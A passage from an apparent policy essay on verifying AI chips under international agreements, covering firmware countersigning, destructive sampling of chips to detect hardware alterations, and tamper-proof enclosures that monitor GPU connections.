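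Firmware needs a second signature as well, because an update can change a chip the day after an inspection. Baker and colleagues propose transferring approval from the chipmaker to the inspecting state. This would stop the maker from acting alone, but it would let a rival state do so instead. Requiring signatures from the maker and from three operators would be fairer. It would probably have to wait for new chips, because makers often fix the earliest start-up code permanently during manufacturing.

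Countersigning cannot show that the chip was uncompromised when it left the factory. The maker might have kept a copy of the private key or hidden an extra function in the circuits. To rule that out, inspectors would have to look inside the chip. Harack and colleagues say no known method can image a finished advanced chip, with its tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, without destroying it. Nor can anyone prove that two chips are identical, so finding one chip clean does not guarantee that another is.

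Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about destroying a random sample of chips. Inspectors would remove each chip's layers one at a time, scan them, and compare the scans with a design that the maker had disclosed. By the earlier arithmetic, a sample of 300 chips, worth $9 million at $30,000 each, would very probably reveal an alteration in 1% of them. If the maker had altered only ten chips in a million, the same sample would have about a 0.3% chance of including one. Sampling is therefore useful for detecting alterations that must be made to many chips, such as secret capacity for training, but poor at catching a spy who needs to alter only one. The maker would also have to reveal designs that it guards as trade secrets.

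Openness is much more practical for the simpler device beside the chip. Older, larger circuits can be imaged reliably, and the two states could publish the design, build it together and take apart a random sample. Scher and Thiergart describe a version in which a secure processor monitors an AI chip and controls which other chips it may connect to. The processor sits inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They think one form of this device could be designed and tested in under two years, then fitted to existing chips. The joint certificate would then belong to the enclosure, and neither NVIDIA nor Huawei could withdraw it.

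The GPU inside the enclosure would remain a black box, but both sides could watch its connections. A hidden shutdown command would have to pass through the enclosure, which might block the command if the operators could recognise it. The enclosure could not detect a shutdown that the maker had built into the GPU's circuits and set for a certain date.
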